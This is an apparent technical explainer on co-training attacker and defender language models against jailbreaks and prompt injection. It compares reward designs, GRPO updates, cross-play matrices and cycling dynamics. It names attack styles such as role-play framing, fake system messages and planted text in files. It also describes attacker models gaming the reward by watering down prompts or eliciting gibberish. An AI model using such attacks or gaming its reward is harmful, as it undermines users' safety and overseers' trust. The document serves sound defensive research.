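# Training Stability When the Safety Reward Comes from a Co-Adapting Adversary

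## How a model is trained against a learning attacker

Developers train language models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, and other people then look for wordings that get past the training. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content it would decline to produce if asked plainly. A *prompt injection* is text hidden in a web page, an email or a file that makes a model follow a stranger's instructions instead of its user's. Deliberately searching for such failures is called *red teaming*. It has mostly run in rounds, in which testers collect attacks against a finished model, developers retrain the model on them, and the testers start over.

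A newer approach, *co-training*, updates two language models in the same training run, at once or in turns. One model, the *attacker*, writes prompts for the other, the *defender*. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when the defender fails, and rewards the defender when it withstands the attack. A *judge*, usually a classifier or another language model, scores each exchange. When the attacker and defender are copies or roles of one model, co-training is usually called *self-play*, though some authors, including OpenAI's, use that term for any co-training.

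Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a fixed list of prompts and a fixed scoring rule. In co-training, the prompts come from an attacker that changes every few steps, and the defender's reward changes as the prompts do. Whether training stays stable depends on the details of the training loop.

### Where the method comes from

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) traces adversarial training back to small-scale image classification. At every step, the trainer computes a small change to each picture that raises the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered picture. The opponent is a calculation that doesn't learn. Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, added a second learner. A generator produces images, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the current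 version of the other.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, liken attacker–defender training to that pairing because the same score enters the two objectives with opposite signs. They credit Ethan Perez and colleagues with the idea of training one language model to red-team another. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022 with reinforcement learning, using a toxicity classifier as the source of reward and keeping the target fixed. With a fixed target, the attacker has an ordinary learning problem, but any repair of the target has to wait for a separate step. Co-training repairs the target while the attacker is learning, so the attacker no longer trains against a fixed target.

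### One training step

Self-RedTeam, introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has the simplest training loop of the recent systems because a single model plays both attacker and defender.

Each step begins with a *seed prompt*, a plain request from the public collection WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and half are benign requests that resemble harmful ones. In one example pair, the harmful request is for a program that deletes government files, and the benign one is for a program that reads public government files. Half the seeds of each kind go straight to the defender, so it keeps training on plain requests. The rest go to the attacker.

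The attacker must rewrite a seed prompt without changing its intent. A harmful seed should become a stealthier request for the same thing, and a benign seed should become a request that looks suspicious but is still innocent. Benign seeds are included because a defender that met only harmful prompts could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker reasons in private before writing its prompt. The defender sees only the finished prompt and also reasons in private before answering.

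The judge, a 7-billion-parameter classifier called WildGuard, now gives three yes-or-no labels. Is the rewritten prompt harmful? Is the answer harmful? Is the answer a refusal? Two reward terms follow from the labels. Write *h* for the size of the harmlessness term and *f* for the size of the refusal term:

| Rewritten prompt | Defender's answer | Harmlessness term | Refusal term | Attacker's game reward |
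|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +h | +f | −h − f |
| Harmful | Complies, with harmful content | −h | −f | +h + f |
| Harmful | Neither refuses nor gives harmful content | +h | −f | −h + f |
| Benign | Refuses | +h | −f | −h + f |
| Benign | Complies harmlessly | +h | +f | −h − f |

The defender's game reward is the sum of its two terms, and the attacker receives the negative of that sum. The attacker can therefore score by drawing out harmful content or by provoking the refusal of an innocent request. In the third row, the defender steers a harmful request toward safe information without formally refusing and loses the refusal term, so the reward favours outright refusal over tactful redirection.

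*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of terms in a system with two separate models, and sets *h* to 1.0 and *f* to 0.5. The defender then receives 1.5 for refusing a harmful prompt and −1.5 for harmful compliance. Refusing a harmless request still earns a positive reward of 0.5, one point below the best available score.

Self-RedTeam adds two reward terms that are separate from the game. Both roles receive a small reward for following the required format for reasoning and answer, and a small penalty for breaking it. The attacker is also rewarded when the judge assigns its rewritten prompt the same class as the seed (harmful or benign), and penalized when the class has changed. The updates then use a separate signal for each role.

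### From rewards to updates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and training samples from those probabilities. A *policy gradient* method then adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded samples become more likely. For one output *y* to a prompt *x*, with reward *r*, the update points along

$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the output, and *b* is a baseline. The difference between reward and baseline is the output's *advantage*. Outputs that beat the baseline become more probable and the others less so, in proportion to the gap. A good baseline leaves the average direction of the update alone and cuts down its noise.

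Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, samples a group of *G* outputs to the same prompt and lets the group serve as its own yardstick:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If the defender answers a harmful prompt four times, refusing three times and complying once, MAGIC's reward values give it 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. These rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 1.30, so each refusal gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the compliant answer gets about −1.73. The update therefore discourages the compliant answer more strongly than it encourages each refusal. If all four answers were refusals, every reward would equal the mean and the advantage formula would give zero divided by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in that case,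 so the defender learns nothing from a prompt that it handles perfectly every time or fails every time.

GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each token, it divides the probability under the new weights by the probability under the weights that produced the sample. Pushing this ratio beyond a narrow band (0.8 to 1.2 in AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues' system) does not improve the training objective any further.

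A second restraint is the *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from drifting from a fixed reference model, normally its own starting point. It measures this drift with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or how far one probability distribution lies from another. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the penalty keeps the attacker's search within human-readable text. Self-RedTeam subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, with a coefficient of 0.01. AdvGRPO adds it to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender. MAGIC sets the coefficient to zero, so it trains without the penalty. The Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO coefficients can't be compared directly because they enter different formulas.

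Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++ rather than GRPO, taking one output per prompt and standardising advantages across the whole batch. Because one set of weights receives both roles' signals, Liu and colleagues standardise the attacker's and defender's advantages separately, which they report was critical. In a pooled batch where the defender wins most rounds, nearly all the attacker's outputs would fall below the common average, and the update would discourage good and bad attacks alike. When attacks are compared only with other attacks, the update still favours the better ones.

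In their AdvGame system, Paulus and colleagues mostly use a judge that picks the better of two candidates instead of giving numerical scores. They argue that language models compare candidates more reliably than they assign calibrated scores. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender answers each of them twice. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, then compares the two prompts by their winning answers. The direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, measured against the reference model. The KL penalty is built into its derivation. Paulus and colleagues also tried IPO, which is closely related to DPO, and a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO with scalar scores.

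### In what sense the attacker sets the reward

In none of these systems does the attacker write the scoring rule. The judge is normally a frozen model, and the same prompt and answer get the same labels late in training as early on, give or take some randomness in the judge. The attacker chooses the prompts on which the judge scores the defender. With *s* for the seed, *x* for the attacker's prompt, *y* for the answer and $R_D$ for the defender's reward, the quantity that the defender tries to raise is

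$$J(\pi_D;\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A(\cdot\mid s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_D(s,x,y)\big].$$

*J* is an average over the attacker's policy $\pi_A$, so it changes when $\pi_A$ changes, even if the defender's weights and the judge's verdicts stay the same.

Suppose a defender gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of plain harmful requests and to 60 per cent of those framed as role-play, and that each safe answer earns +1 and each harmful one −1. Its average reward is 0.9 on plain requests and −0.2 on role-play. Against an attacker that uses role-play a tenth of the time, it averages 0.79. If the attacker learns to use role-play nine times in ten, the same defender averages −0.09. The training log would show a collapse in reward even though the defender was exactly as safe as before. A defender's reward can also rise because the attacker has got worse.

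The attacker also influences the reward more subtly, through the labels. In Self-RedTeam, the refusal term depends on whether the *rewritten* prompt is harmful, so the attacker's wording determines which row of the table applies. The faithfulness bonus is meant to discourage the attacker from changing the row. Wen and colleagues tie the refusal term to the *seed* instead, so rewording can't change the row, but their attacker's reward has no faithfulness term. If the attacker waters down a harmful seed until it is innocent and the defender sensibly answers, the defender loses the refusal term for a correct response. With MAGIC's reward values, the attacker then gets −0.5, compared with −1.5 for a faithful attack that the defender refuses. An attacker that cannot break the defender therefore scores higher by drifting off the subject, and its instructions are the only safeguard against this.

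Other designs are stricter about unfaithful prompts. AdvGame's judge always ranks a faithful attack above an unfaithful one, and when the attack is unfaithful, it picks between the defender's two answers at random. Bullwinkel and colleagues have the judge score both the attacker's prompt and the defender's answer, with fidelity to the original objective as a multiplier, so a prompt that abandons the objective earns almost no reward from this scoring, however fluent it is. Wallace and colleagues give an invalid attack a reward of zero.

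### Six systems compared

Most of the recent evidence comes from six systems, five of which have already been introduced. The sixth, DACE (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), builds on MAGIC by adding a bonus for varied attacks and a store of old attacks for the defender to revisit.

| System | Weights | Update rule | Order of updates | Payoffs | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | REINFORCE++ | Both roles together | Zero-sum core, plus format and faithfulness terms | 3B–14B |
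| AdvGame | Separate | DPO or IPO on judged pairs; a GRPO variant | Both models together | General-sum | 7B–8B |
| MAGIC | Separate | GRPO | Turns of 15 steps, defender first | Zero-sum core, plus an attacker format term | 7B–14B |
| AdvGRPO | Separate | GRPO, each reward channel normalised on its own | Turns of 10 steps | General-sum | 7B defender; 7B or 14B attacker |
| DACE | Separate | GRPO | Turns of one step, attacker first | Zero-sum core, made general-sum by attacker bonuses | 7B–14B |
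| GPT-Red | Separate; one attacker, many defenders | Reinforcement learning | Both sides in each iteration | General-sum, "typically asymmetric" | Attacker starts from GPT-5.5 |

(B stands for billions of parameters. A game is *zero-sum* when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and *general-sum* otherwise.)

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the attacker and defender should share weights. Liu and colleagues consider sharing efficient, since self-play needs no more graphics memory than training the defender alone and takes only 44 to 48 per cent longer. Wen and colleagues object that opposite objectives pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Paulus and colleagues go further and argue that a model that will write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is already unsafe to deploy as a defender. Careful normalisation cannot answer this last objection, because it concerns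 what the finished model has learned. An experimenter could test it directly by giving a trained Self-RedTeam defender the attacker's instructions.

Paulus and colleagues argue that a strictly zero-sum reward makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker can reduce the defender to gibberish, the defender has neither helped nor declined well, so the attacker wins even though neither model has learned anything about safety. AdvGame therefore swaps the goals instead of negating the defender's score. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a benign one, and gibberish does neither. AdvGRPO departs from zero-sum differently. Its defender receives benign requests directly and earns a helpfulness score that does not affect the attacker's reward, so the attacker never gains by provoking a needless refusal.

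Self-RedTeam and MAGIC are not strictly zero-sum either if we count the extra terms. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as soft constraints on which policies each player may use, with a zero-sum game inside those constraints. The section on cycles and guarantees discusses whether this is enough for the theory to hold, which is a question about equilibria.

When the attacker and defender take turns training, what is compared within a group of samples depends on whose turn it is. In MAGIC's defender phase, the attacker is frozen and writes one attack per seed. The defender answers it four times, and those answers are compared. In the attacker phase, the defender is frozen. The attacker writes four attacks per seed, the defender answers each once, and the attacks are compared. Each side trains against a fixed opponent for 15 steps, then against one that has had 15 steps of updates. DACE shortens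 this interval to one step, while Self-RedTeam and AdvGame have no frozen phase.

Most of the systems also need preparation before the loop can start, because a model with ordinary safety training tends to refuse to act as the attacker. Wen and colleagues first train their attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies, and Yu and colleagues do something similar with examples that name the strategy in use. Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone against a frozen model, GPT-4.1, before co-training begins. Paulus and colleagues start their Llama experiments from a version of the model with its refusals removed. The initial attacker is therefore a design decision, and its strength partly determines a system's results.

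GPT-Red differs from the other five in method as well as scale. OpenAI built it mainly for prompt injection, so its attacker usually plants text in material the defender reads rather than rewriting a request. The training procedure picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one search result or one file, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. The attacker can test drafts on the defender and read the results before submitting a final version. If automatic checks accept the attack, the defender resumes its task with the planted text in view. The attacker is rewarded for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and still finishing the original task. Direct injections and jailbreaks have their own environments. In the direct-injection environments, where a program can check who won, the rewards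 are often symmetric.

It is unclear how far GPT-Red's largest run counts as co-training. Wallace and colleagues describe the method as training the attacker and a population of defenders simultaneously, and they do this with a smaller defender in their controlled experiments. For the final large run, however, they say the attacker trained on "a suite of past defender models", up to and including GPT-5.5. The two descriptions are compatible if the past models kept learning during the run, but if they were frozen, the run was closer to Perez's arrangement with many targets. GPT-5.6, the production model, then learned from attacks that GPT-Red generated during its own reinforcement learning.

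These systems differ widely in training compute. A Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four GPUs, and AdvGame's runs were allotted 48 hours on sixteen. Wallace and colleagues report that training GPT-Red took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production GPT-5 model. Almost all the detailed measurements of instability come from the small systems, where a research group has enough compute to run the same experiment several times with one part removed.

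## Why a moving attacker unsettles the gradient, and how to see it

The policy gradient is the slope of *J*, the defender's average reward, at the current pair of models. Write $D_t$ and $A_t$ for the defender and attacker after *t* updates. Every attack in the batch at step *t* came from $A_t$, so the batch estimates

$$\nabla_D\,J(D;A_t)\quad\text{at } D=D_t.$$

With enough samples, this direction raises the defender's reward fastest against $A_t$. But the attacker may also take a step before the next batch. In that case, the next batch scores the defender on $J(\,\cdot\,;A_{t+1})$, a different function with a different slope.

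The defender in the earlier example does well on plain harmful requests and badly on role-play. Suppose a change to its weights would add 0.02 to its average reward on plain requests and subtract 0.05 from its average reward on role-play. Against an attacker that uses role-play a tenth of the time, the change raises the overall average by 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.013, so the gradient points towards it. Against an attacker that uses role-play nine times in ten, the same change lowers the average by 0.043. If the attacker shifts from the first mix to the second after the update, the defender has moved the wrong way, even though the gradient was accurate when the trainer computed it.

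*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies this arrangement as independent learning, in which each player updates its policy from its own rewards and treats everything else as a fixed environment. In the paper's zero-sum games, one player performs gradient descent on a shared value function while the other performs gradient ascent. Each update changes the distribution of experience the other player learns from, which can break the assumptions behind single-learner algorithms. The players may also cycle without converging, a possibility studied in equilibrium theory.

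### Splitting a change in reward

Between one step and the next, the defender's average reward changes for two reasons. Adding and subtracting the new defender's reward against the *old* attacker separates them:

$$J(D_{t+1};A_{t+1})-J(D_t;A_t)=\underbrace{J(D_{t+1};A_t)-J(D_t;A_t)}_{\text{defender's own update}}+\underbrace{J(D_{t+1};A_{t+1})-J(D_{t+1};A_t)}_{\text{attacker's update}}$$

Suppose the defender cuts its rate of harmful answers on role-play from 60 to 40 per cent, while the attacker raises its use of role-play from 10 to 90 per cent of prompts. Under the same scoring as before, the average rewards are:

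| | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old defender | 0.79 | −0.09 |
| New defender | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The training log contains only two values, 0.79 and then 0.27. The defender's own update contributed +0.04 and the attacker's contributed −0.56, for a net change of −0.52. Someone reading the log would conclude that training had damaged the defender, even though the defender had become safer.

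The split depends on the order in which we swap the models, and neither order is more correct. If we swap the attacker first, its part is −0.88 and the defender's is +0.36. The order matters because the defender's new skill helps little against an attacker that seldom uses role-play but a lot against one that relies on it.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes shifts caused by other learners' updates as the fundamental challenge of multi-agent learning. In co-training, these shifts also differ from random drift, because training pushes the attacker towards prompts on which the defender fails. The attacker's part of the split therefore tends to be negative, at least when the rewards are close to zero-sum and the attacker's steps are small enough for its gradient to predict their effect.

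Training the attacker and defender in turns makes it easier to separate their effects on the reward. In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues freeze the attacker during the defender's phase, so any trend in reward beyond sampling noise comes from the defender's own learning. The jump in reward between the end of one defender phase and the start of the next comes from the attacker. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame update both models together, which mixes the two effects in the log. To separate them, an experimenter has to save old attackers and run the new defender against them.

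### What the update rule leaves out

GRPO's clipped probability ratio does correct for a changing policy, but only for the learner's own. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow several gradient steps on one batch, and the clipping begins to matter on the second pass, once the defender's weights differ from those that produced the answers. Reweighting a batch for a change in both models would take a product of two ratios:

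$$\frac{\pi_{D'}(y\mid x)}{\pi_D(y\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_{A'}(x\mid s)}{\pi_A(x\mid s)},$$

where the primes mark the new policies. The defender's update includes only the left-hand ratio. In the role-play example, the attacker's ratio would be 9 for role-play prompts and one-ninth for plain ones. The defender's ratio could stay between 0.8 and 1.2 throughout, and the clipping would do nothing about the ninefold shift. Nor could a trainer simply add the missing factor when both models update together, because the attacker's new weights don't exist yet.

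*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same omission in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO takes its clipped ratio. The paper splits the shift a learner faces into an endogenous part, caused by its own update, and an exogenous part, caused by the other learners' updates. The exogenous part breaks the usual argument that small enough steps cannot make a policy worse. The paper recovers a guarantee by limiting how far *all* the policies move, which in practice means setting the clipping range according to the number of learners.

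Their guarantee covers teams that share one reward. It can't extend to an attacker and a defender with opposite rewards, because both can't gain at once. A weaker bound still holds, though. The attacker's part of the change in *J* is at most the range of the reward times the distance between the old and new attackers, where distance is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of prompts. In the example this limit is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, well above the actual 0.56. A KL penalty or clipping on the *attacker* therefore also steadies the defender's reward. MAGIC trains without the KL penalty, so only clipping and small steps keep its attacker from moving far.

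Normalising the advantages also removes information about the level of the reward. Suppose a judge gives four answers to one prompt safety scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +0.58 for the better answers and −1.73 for the worst. If a stronger attacker lowers the scores to 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the advantages are exactly the same. The defender gets the same training signal as before, although its answers have become far less safe. With all-or-nothing rewards, the level has some effect because the rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude.

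Comparing answers to the same prompt mostly helps, because a baseline that lagged behind the attacker would give every answer, even the best available, a negative advantage as soon as the attacks got harder. But it also makes a losing defender hard to spot from the size of the updates, so the raw rewards have to be logged separately. Self-RedTeam's normalisation over a whole batch removes the average reward in much the same way.

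### The view from multi-agent learning

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes a *Markov decision process*, in which a learner moves between states by choosing actions, and the odds of each move and the rewards that follow stay the same over time. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, explain why this assumption fails when several learners share an environment. The value of a state then depends on everyone's policies, so each learner's optimal policy is a best response to the others and can change whenever they learn. Researchers call this *nonstationarity*, or the moving target problem. If the others stop learning, the environment is a fixed decision process again, even if they still act at random, and single-agent methods suffice.

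*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from the nonstationarity a lone learner faces when the environment itself changes. Here the rules of the game may stay the same while each player's experience of it shifts. The problem gets worse the less the learners know about each other's policies, and a defender that sees only finished prompts knows very little about the attacker's policy.

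Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms into five groups, in order of sophistication. The simplest ignore an opponent's changes, treating them as noise. Others forget old experience, respond to a particular class of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about how the opponent is reasoning about them. A defender trained with plain GRPO belongs mainly in the first group, although drawing fresh attacks for each batch is a crude form of forgetting.

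For language models, the standard account fits the attacker better than the defender. In a single exchange with a frozen judge, a good answer to a given prompt usually remains good whoever wrote the prompt. The attacker changes only how often the prompt appears. A moving attacker would therefore not harm a defender that answered every possible prompt well. Real defenders have trouble because they use one set of weights for all prompts, and training on the prompts that are common now can worsen their answers to earlier ones. The attacker's problem is nonstationary in a stronger sense, because the reward for a given prompt depends on how the defender currently responds to it.

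MAGIC is a partial exception on the defender's side. Its refusal reward depends on the original seed, which the defender cannot see. An ambiguous prompt might come from a harmful seed or a benign one, so the better answer depends on how often the attacker currently produces such prompts from each kind of seed.

### Why a reward curve cannot show progress

Researchers usually monitor training by plotting reward or *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacks that draw a harmful or hijacked response, against training steps. If ASR stays near 40 per cent for a whole run, the attacker and defender may be improving at the same pace, or neither may be learning anything. They may also be cycling, with the attacker returning to old attacks as the defender loses its resistance to them.

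Researchers who evolved competing programs met this problem in the 1990s. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, called it the Red Queen problem. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen must keep running to stay where she is. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen had compared her to species that must keep adapting because their rivals do.

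Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call plots of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless" as a test of progress, because each generation faces different opponents. That is slightly too harsh for co-training. A reward that falls to its minimum and stays there is a useful warning, and when the opponent is frozen, a rising curve does show improvement against that opponent. But their objection holds for judging progress over a whole run in which both models change.

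### Reading a cross-play matrix

Cliff and Miller's remedy was to save the best individual from each generation and play it against the other side's ancestors. The equivalent for language models is to save copies of both models at intervals and run every saved attacker against every saved defender, with the same seeds and the same judge. The resulting table is a *cross-play matrix*. Here is an invented example with three checkpoints of each model, giving ASR in per cent:

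| Steady progress | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Attacker 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Attacker 3 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right pairs models from the same point in training. An ordinary training curve records only these values, which stay flat. But across each row, each new defender resists the same attacker better than the last, and down each column, each new attacker does better against the same defender.

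A second run could have the same diagonal:

| Cycle | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Attacker 2 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Attacker 3 | 10 | 70 | 40 |

Each defender resists the attacker just before it, so training has worked at every step in a narrow sense. But defender 3 is highly vulnerable to attacker 1, which defender 2 had blocked almost completely. Yu and colleagues define forgetting as this kind of rise in vulnerability, measured on attacks that had succeeded before. Attacker 3 also rarely succeeds against defender 1. Every defender has an average ASR of 40 per cent across the three attackers, whereas in the first table the averages fall from 60 to 40 to 23. If neither model had learned anything, all nine cells would be 40.

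The step-by-step split of the reward would not have exposed the cycle. Replacing defender 1 with defender 2 lowers attacker 1's ASR from 40 to 10, and replacing attacker 1 with attacker 2 brings the ASR back to 40. Both this round and the next look like healthy competition. Only the cells far from the diagonal distinguish that from a cycle, so a matrix needs checkpoints that are far apart in training.

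Real matrices are seldom this clear. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 rock–paper–scissors players over 256 generations. With a simple genetic encoding, they got a regular cycle of about 40 generations and clear diagonal bands in the matrix. They also examined 22 published plots and found no regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern. Their own experiments show that either irregular cycling or random drift can produce this pattern. They advise pairing the matrix with a direct record of what the players are doing. For language models, that would mean reading the attacks or sorting them by type. The timing of checkpoints also matters, because saving a checkpoint every 40 generations from that regular cycle would have sampled the players at the same phase each time and made the cycle look like stagnation.

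The matrix is also subject to sampling noise. If each cell is estimated from 100 independent attacks and the true ASR is 40 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ten points either way, as large as some of the differences in the first table. If the models have learned to exploit the judge, the resulting error will affect the whole matrix.

ASR also leaves out helpfulness, so any co-trained defender should be scored separately on benign tasks, as in *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026). The defender in *FORK* is a guardrail, a model that approves or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. Both the guardrail and the attacker improve by rewriting their instructions, while their weights stay fixed. During training, *FORK* uses a cross-play matrix to choose saved opponents that expose each side's current weaknesses, because practice against only the latest attacker can bring back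 weaknesses that had been fixed.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress. *Local* progress is improvement against recent opponents, *historical* progress is improvement against past ones, and *global* progress is improvement against all possible opponents. A matrix built from one run is a limited measure of global progress, because two models trained together may share the same blind spots. Testing a defender against later attackers from its own run gives some indication of global progress, but testing it against opponents that evolved in separate runs gives a better estimate.

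### What recent runs show

Wallace and colleagues report a training curve and a cross-play comparison from controlled experiments with GPT-Red's training method. The attacker started as an internal "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse, and the defender started as a smaller GPT-5-series model. The tasks came from IH-Challenge, a dataset for testing whether a model follows higher-priority instructions, such as keeping a PIN secret, when a lower-priority message is meant to override them.

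The attacker's training ASR repeatedly dipped and recovered. Wallace and colleagues match the dips to moments when the defender had patched one strategy and the attacker had not yet found another, and they regard this as healthy learning. The dips alone would fit just as well with a cycle in which the attacker and defender keep returning to earlier strategies. The attacks themselves are better evidence of learning, because simple ones, such as text posing as a new system message, appeared early, while elaborate ones, such as text imitating the defender's own private reasoning, appeared only later.

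The cross-play comparison is even stronger evidence against cycling on the attacker's side. Later attackers were nearly monotonically better at breaking all the saved defenders, old and new, whereas in the invented cycle above, attacker 3 does worst of all against defender 1. Wallace and colleagues also trained the attacker alone. Those attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on and worse against others, which suggests that the moving defender helped make the co-trained attackers more general.

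None of this shows that the defenders improved, because attackers could get steadily stronger against defenders that did not change. Wallace and colleagues tested for improvement with held-out direct prompt injections, and the defender's robustness to them rose roughly monotonically during co-training. It rose faster and finished higher than when the defender trained against frozen attackers, including one that could query the defender and refine its attacks. This is good evidence of progress beyond the training tasks, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar attackers, since five of the six direct-injection benchmarks they describe for GPT-5.6 consist of attacks that GPT-Red generated.

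AdvGRPO's curves have a different shape. In the run that Bullwinkel and colleagues plot, a 14-billion-parameter attacker with prior training scores highly at first against an untrained 7-billion-parameter defender. The defender's safety reward then rises as the attacker's reward falls, and both fluctuate before settling after around 500 steps. The defender's helpfulness on benign requests stays high throughout. They call this convergence, which fairly describes the curves. The defender may have learned to handle any attack the attacker could produce, but the curves would also level off if the attacker had stopped producing new ones.

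Their results on external benchmarks suggest some of each. Training with the 14-billion-parameter attacker cut the defender's ASR on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 18.8 to 4.7 per cent. On a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which differ more from the training attacks, it fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 per cent.

The settling time also matters for interpreting their comparison of training recipes, in which every run stopped at 300 steps. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of ASR on the adversarial WildJailbreak test was 5.4 points for the full recipe and 16.9 points when the attacker had no prior training. If rewards in those runs were still fluctuating at step 300, part of that spread may reflect where each run was in its fluctuations when it stopped.

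## Cycles, equilibria and what the theory guarantees

A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, where the defender tries to raise *J* and the attacker tries to lower it, no attacker can push an equilibrium defender's reward below the equilibrium value. Every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. But gradient training may never reach it, and a run that keeps missing it could produce a cyclic cross-play matrix like the one above. A game with only two numbers shows most of the possible behaviour.

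### A game with two numbers

Suppose there are two styles of attack, role-play and flattery, and the defender can get better at resisting one only by getting worse at resisting the other. It resists role-play with probability ½ + *y* and flattery with probability ½ − *y*. The attacker uses role-play in a share ½ + *x* of its prompts and flattery in the rest. The defender then resists this share of all attacks:

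$$(\tfrac12+x)(\tfrac12+y)+(\tfrac12-x)(\tfrac12-y)=\tfrac12+2xy.$$

The constant doesn't affect either player's choices, and we can absorb the 2 into the learning rate. That leaves the game *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*, in which the attacker moves *x* to lower *f* and the defender moves *y* to raise it. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, where the attacker splits its prompts evenly and the defender resists half of each style.

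If both players take a gradient step at the same moment with learning rate η, *x* becomes *x* − η*y* and *y* becomes *y* + η*x*. The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore takes the pair further away, however small η is. With η = 0.1, the pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and after 100 steps its distance has grown 1.64-fold.

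If the players alternate, so that the defender responds to the attacker's *new* position, *x*² + *y*² − η*xy* stays constant and the players move around a fixed ellipse. Starting from *y* = 0 with η = 0.1, their distance from the origin stays within 3 per cent of its initial value, so they never converge.

Longer turns make this worse. The gradient from a frozen opponent doesn't change during a turn, so taking *k* steps per turn is equivalent to alternating single steps with a learning rate of *k*η. With 15 steps per turn and η = 0.1, the distance varies by a factor of about 2.6 over a cycle. With 20 or more, it grows without limit unless something confines *x* and *y*.

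Suppose each player also has a quadratic penalty of weight λ = 0.1, equal to (λ/2)*x*² for the attacker and (λ/2)*y*² for the defender. Each simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηλ)² + η² = 0.9901, so the pair spirals inwards.

| Update, with η = 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Simultaneous, with penalty of weight 0.1 | 0.61 |

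The penalty shrinks the distance only if the learning rate is below 2λ/(1 + λ²), which is about 0.198 in this case. At η = 0.2, the distance grows again with the same penalty.

The KL penalty in language-model training works similarly. It is also part of the objective, and it is roughly quadratic for small changes in a policy. But it pulls towards the reference model, whereas the penalty in the example pulls towards the equilibrium. Suppose the game starts at *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0, and we centre the penalty there. With a weight of 0.1, training settles near *x* = 0.004 and *y* = 0.04, close to the true equilibrium. With a weight of 1, it settles faster but at *x* = *y* = 0.2, where the defender resists 70 per cent of role-play but only 30 per cent of flattery.

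### Which learners cycle

The circling also occurs outside this example. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of methods called "follow the regularized leader". Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far and chooses the mix of actions that maximises this total minus a convex function, the regulariser. The family includes versions of gradient descent and of multiplicative weights, a rule that raises an action's probability exponentially with its payoff.

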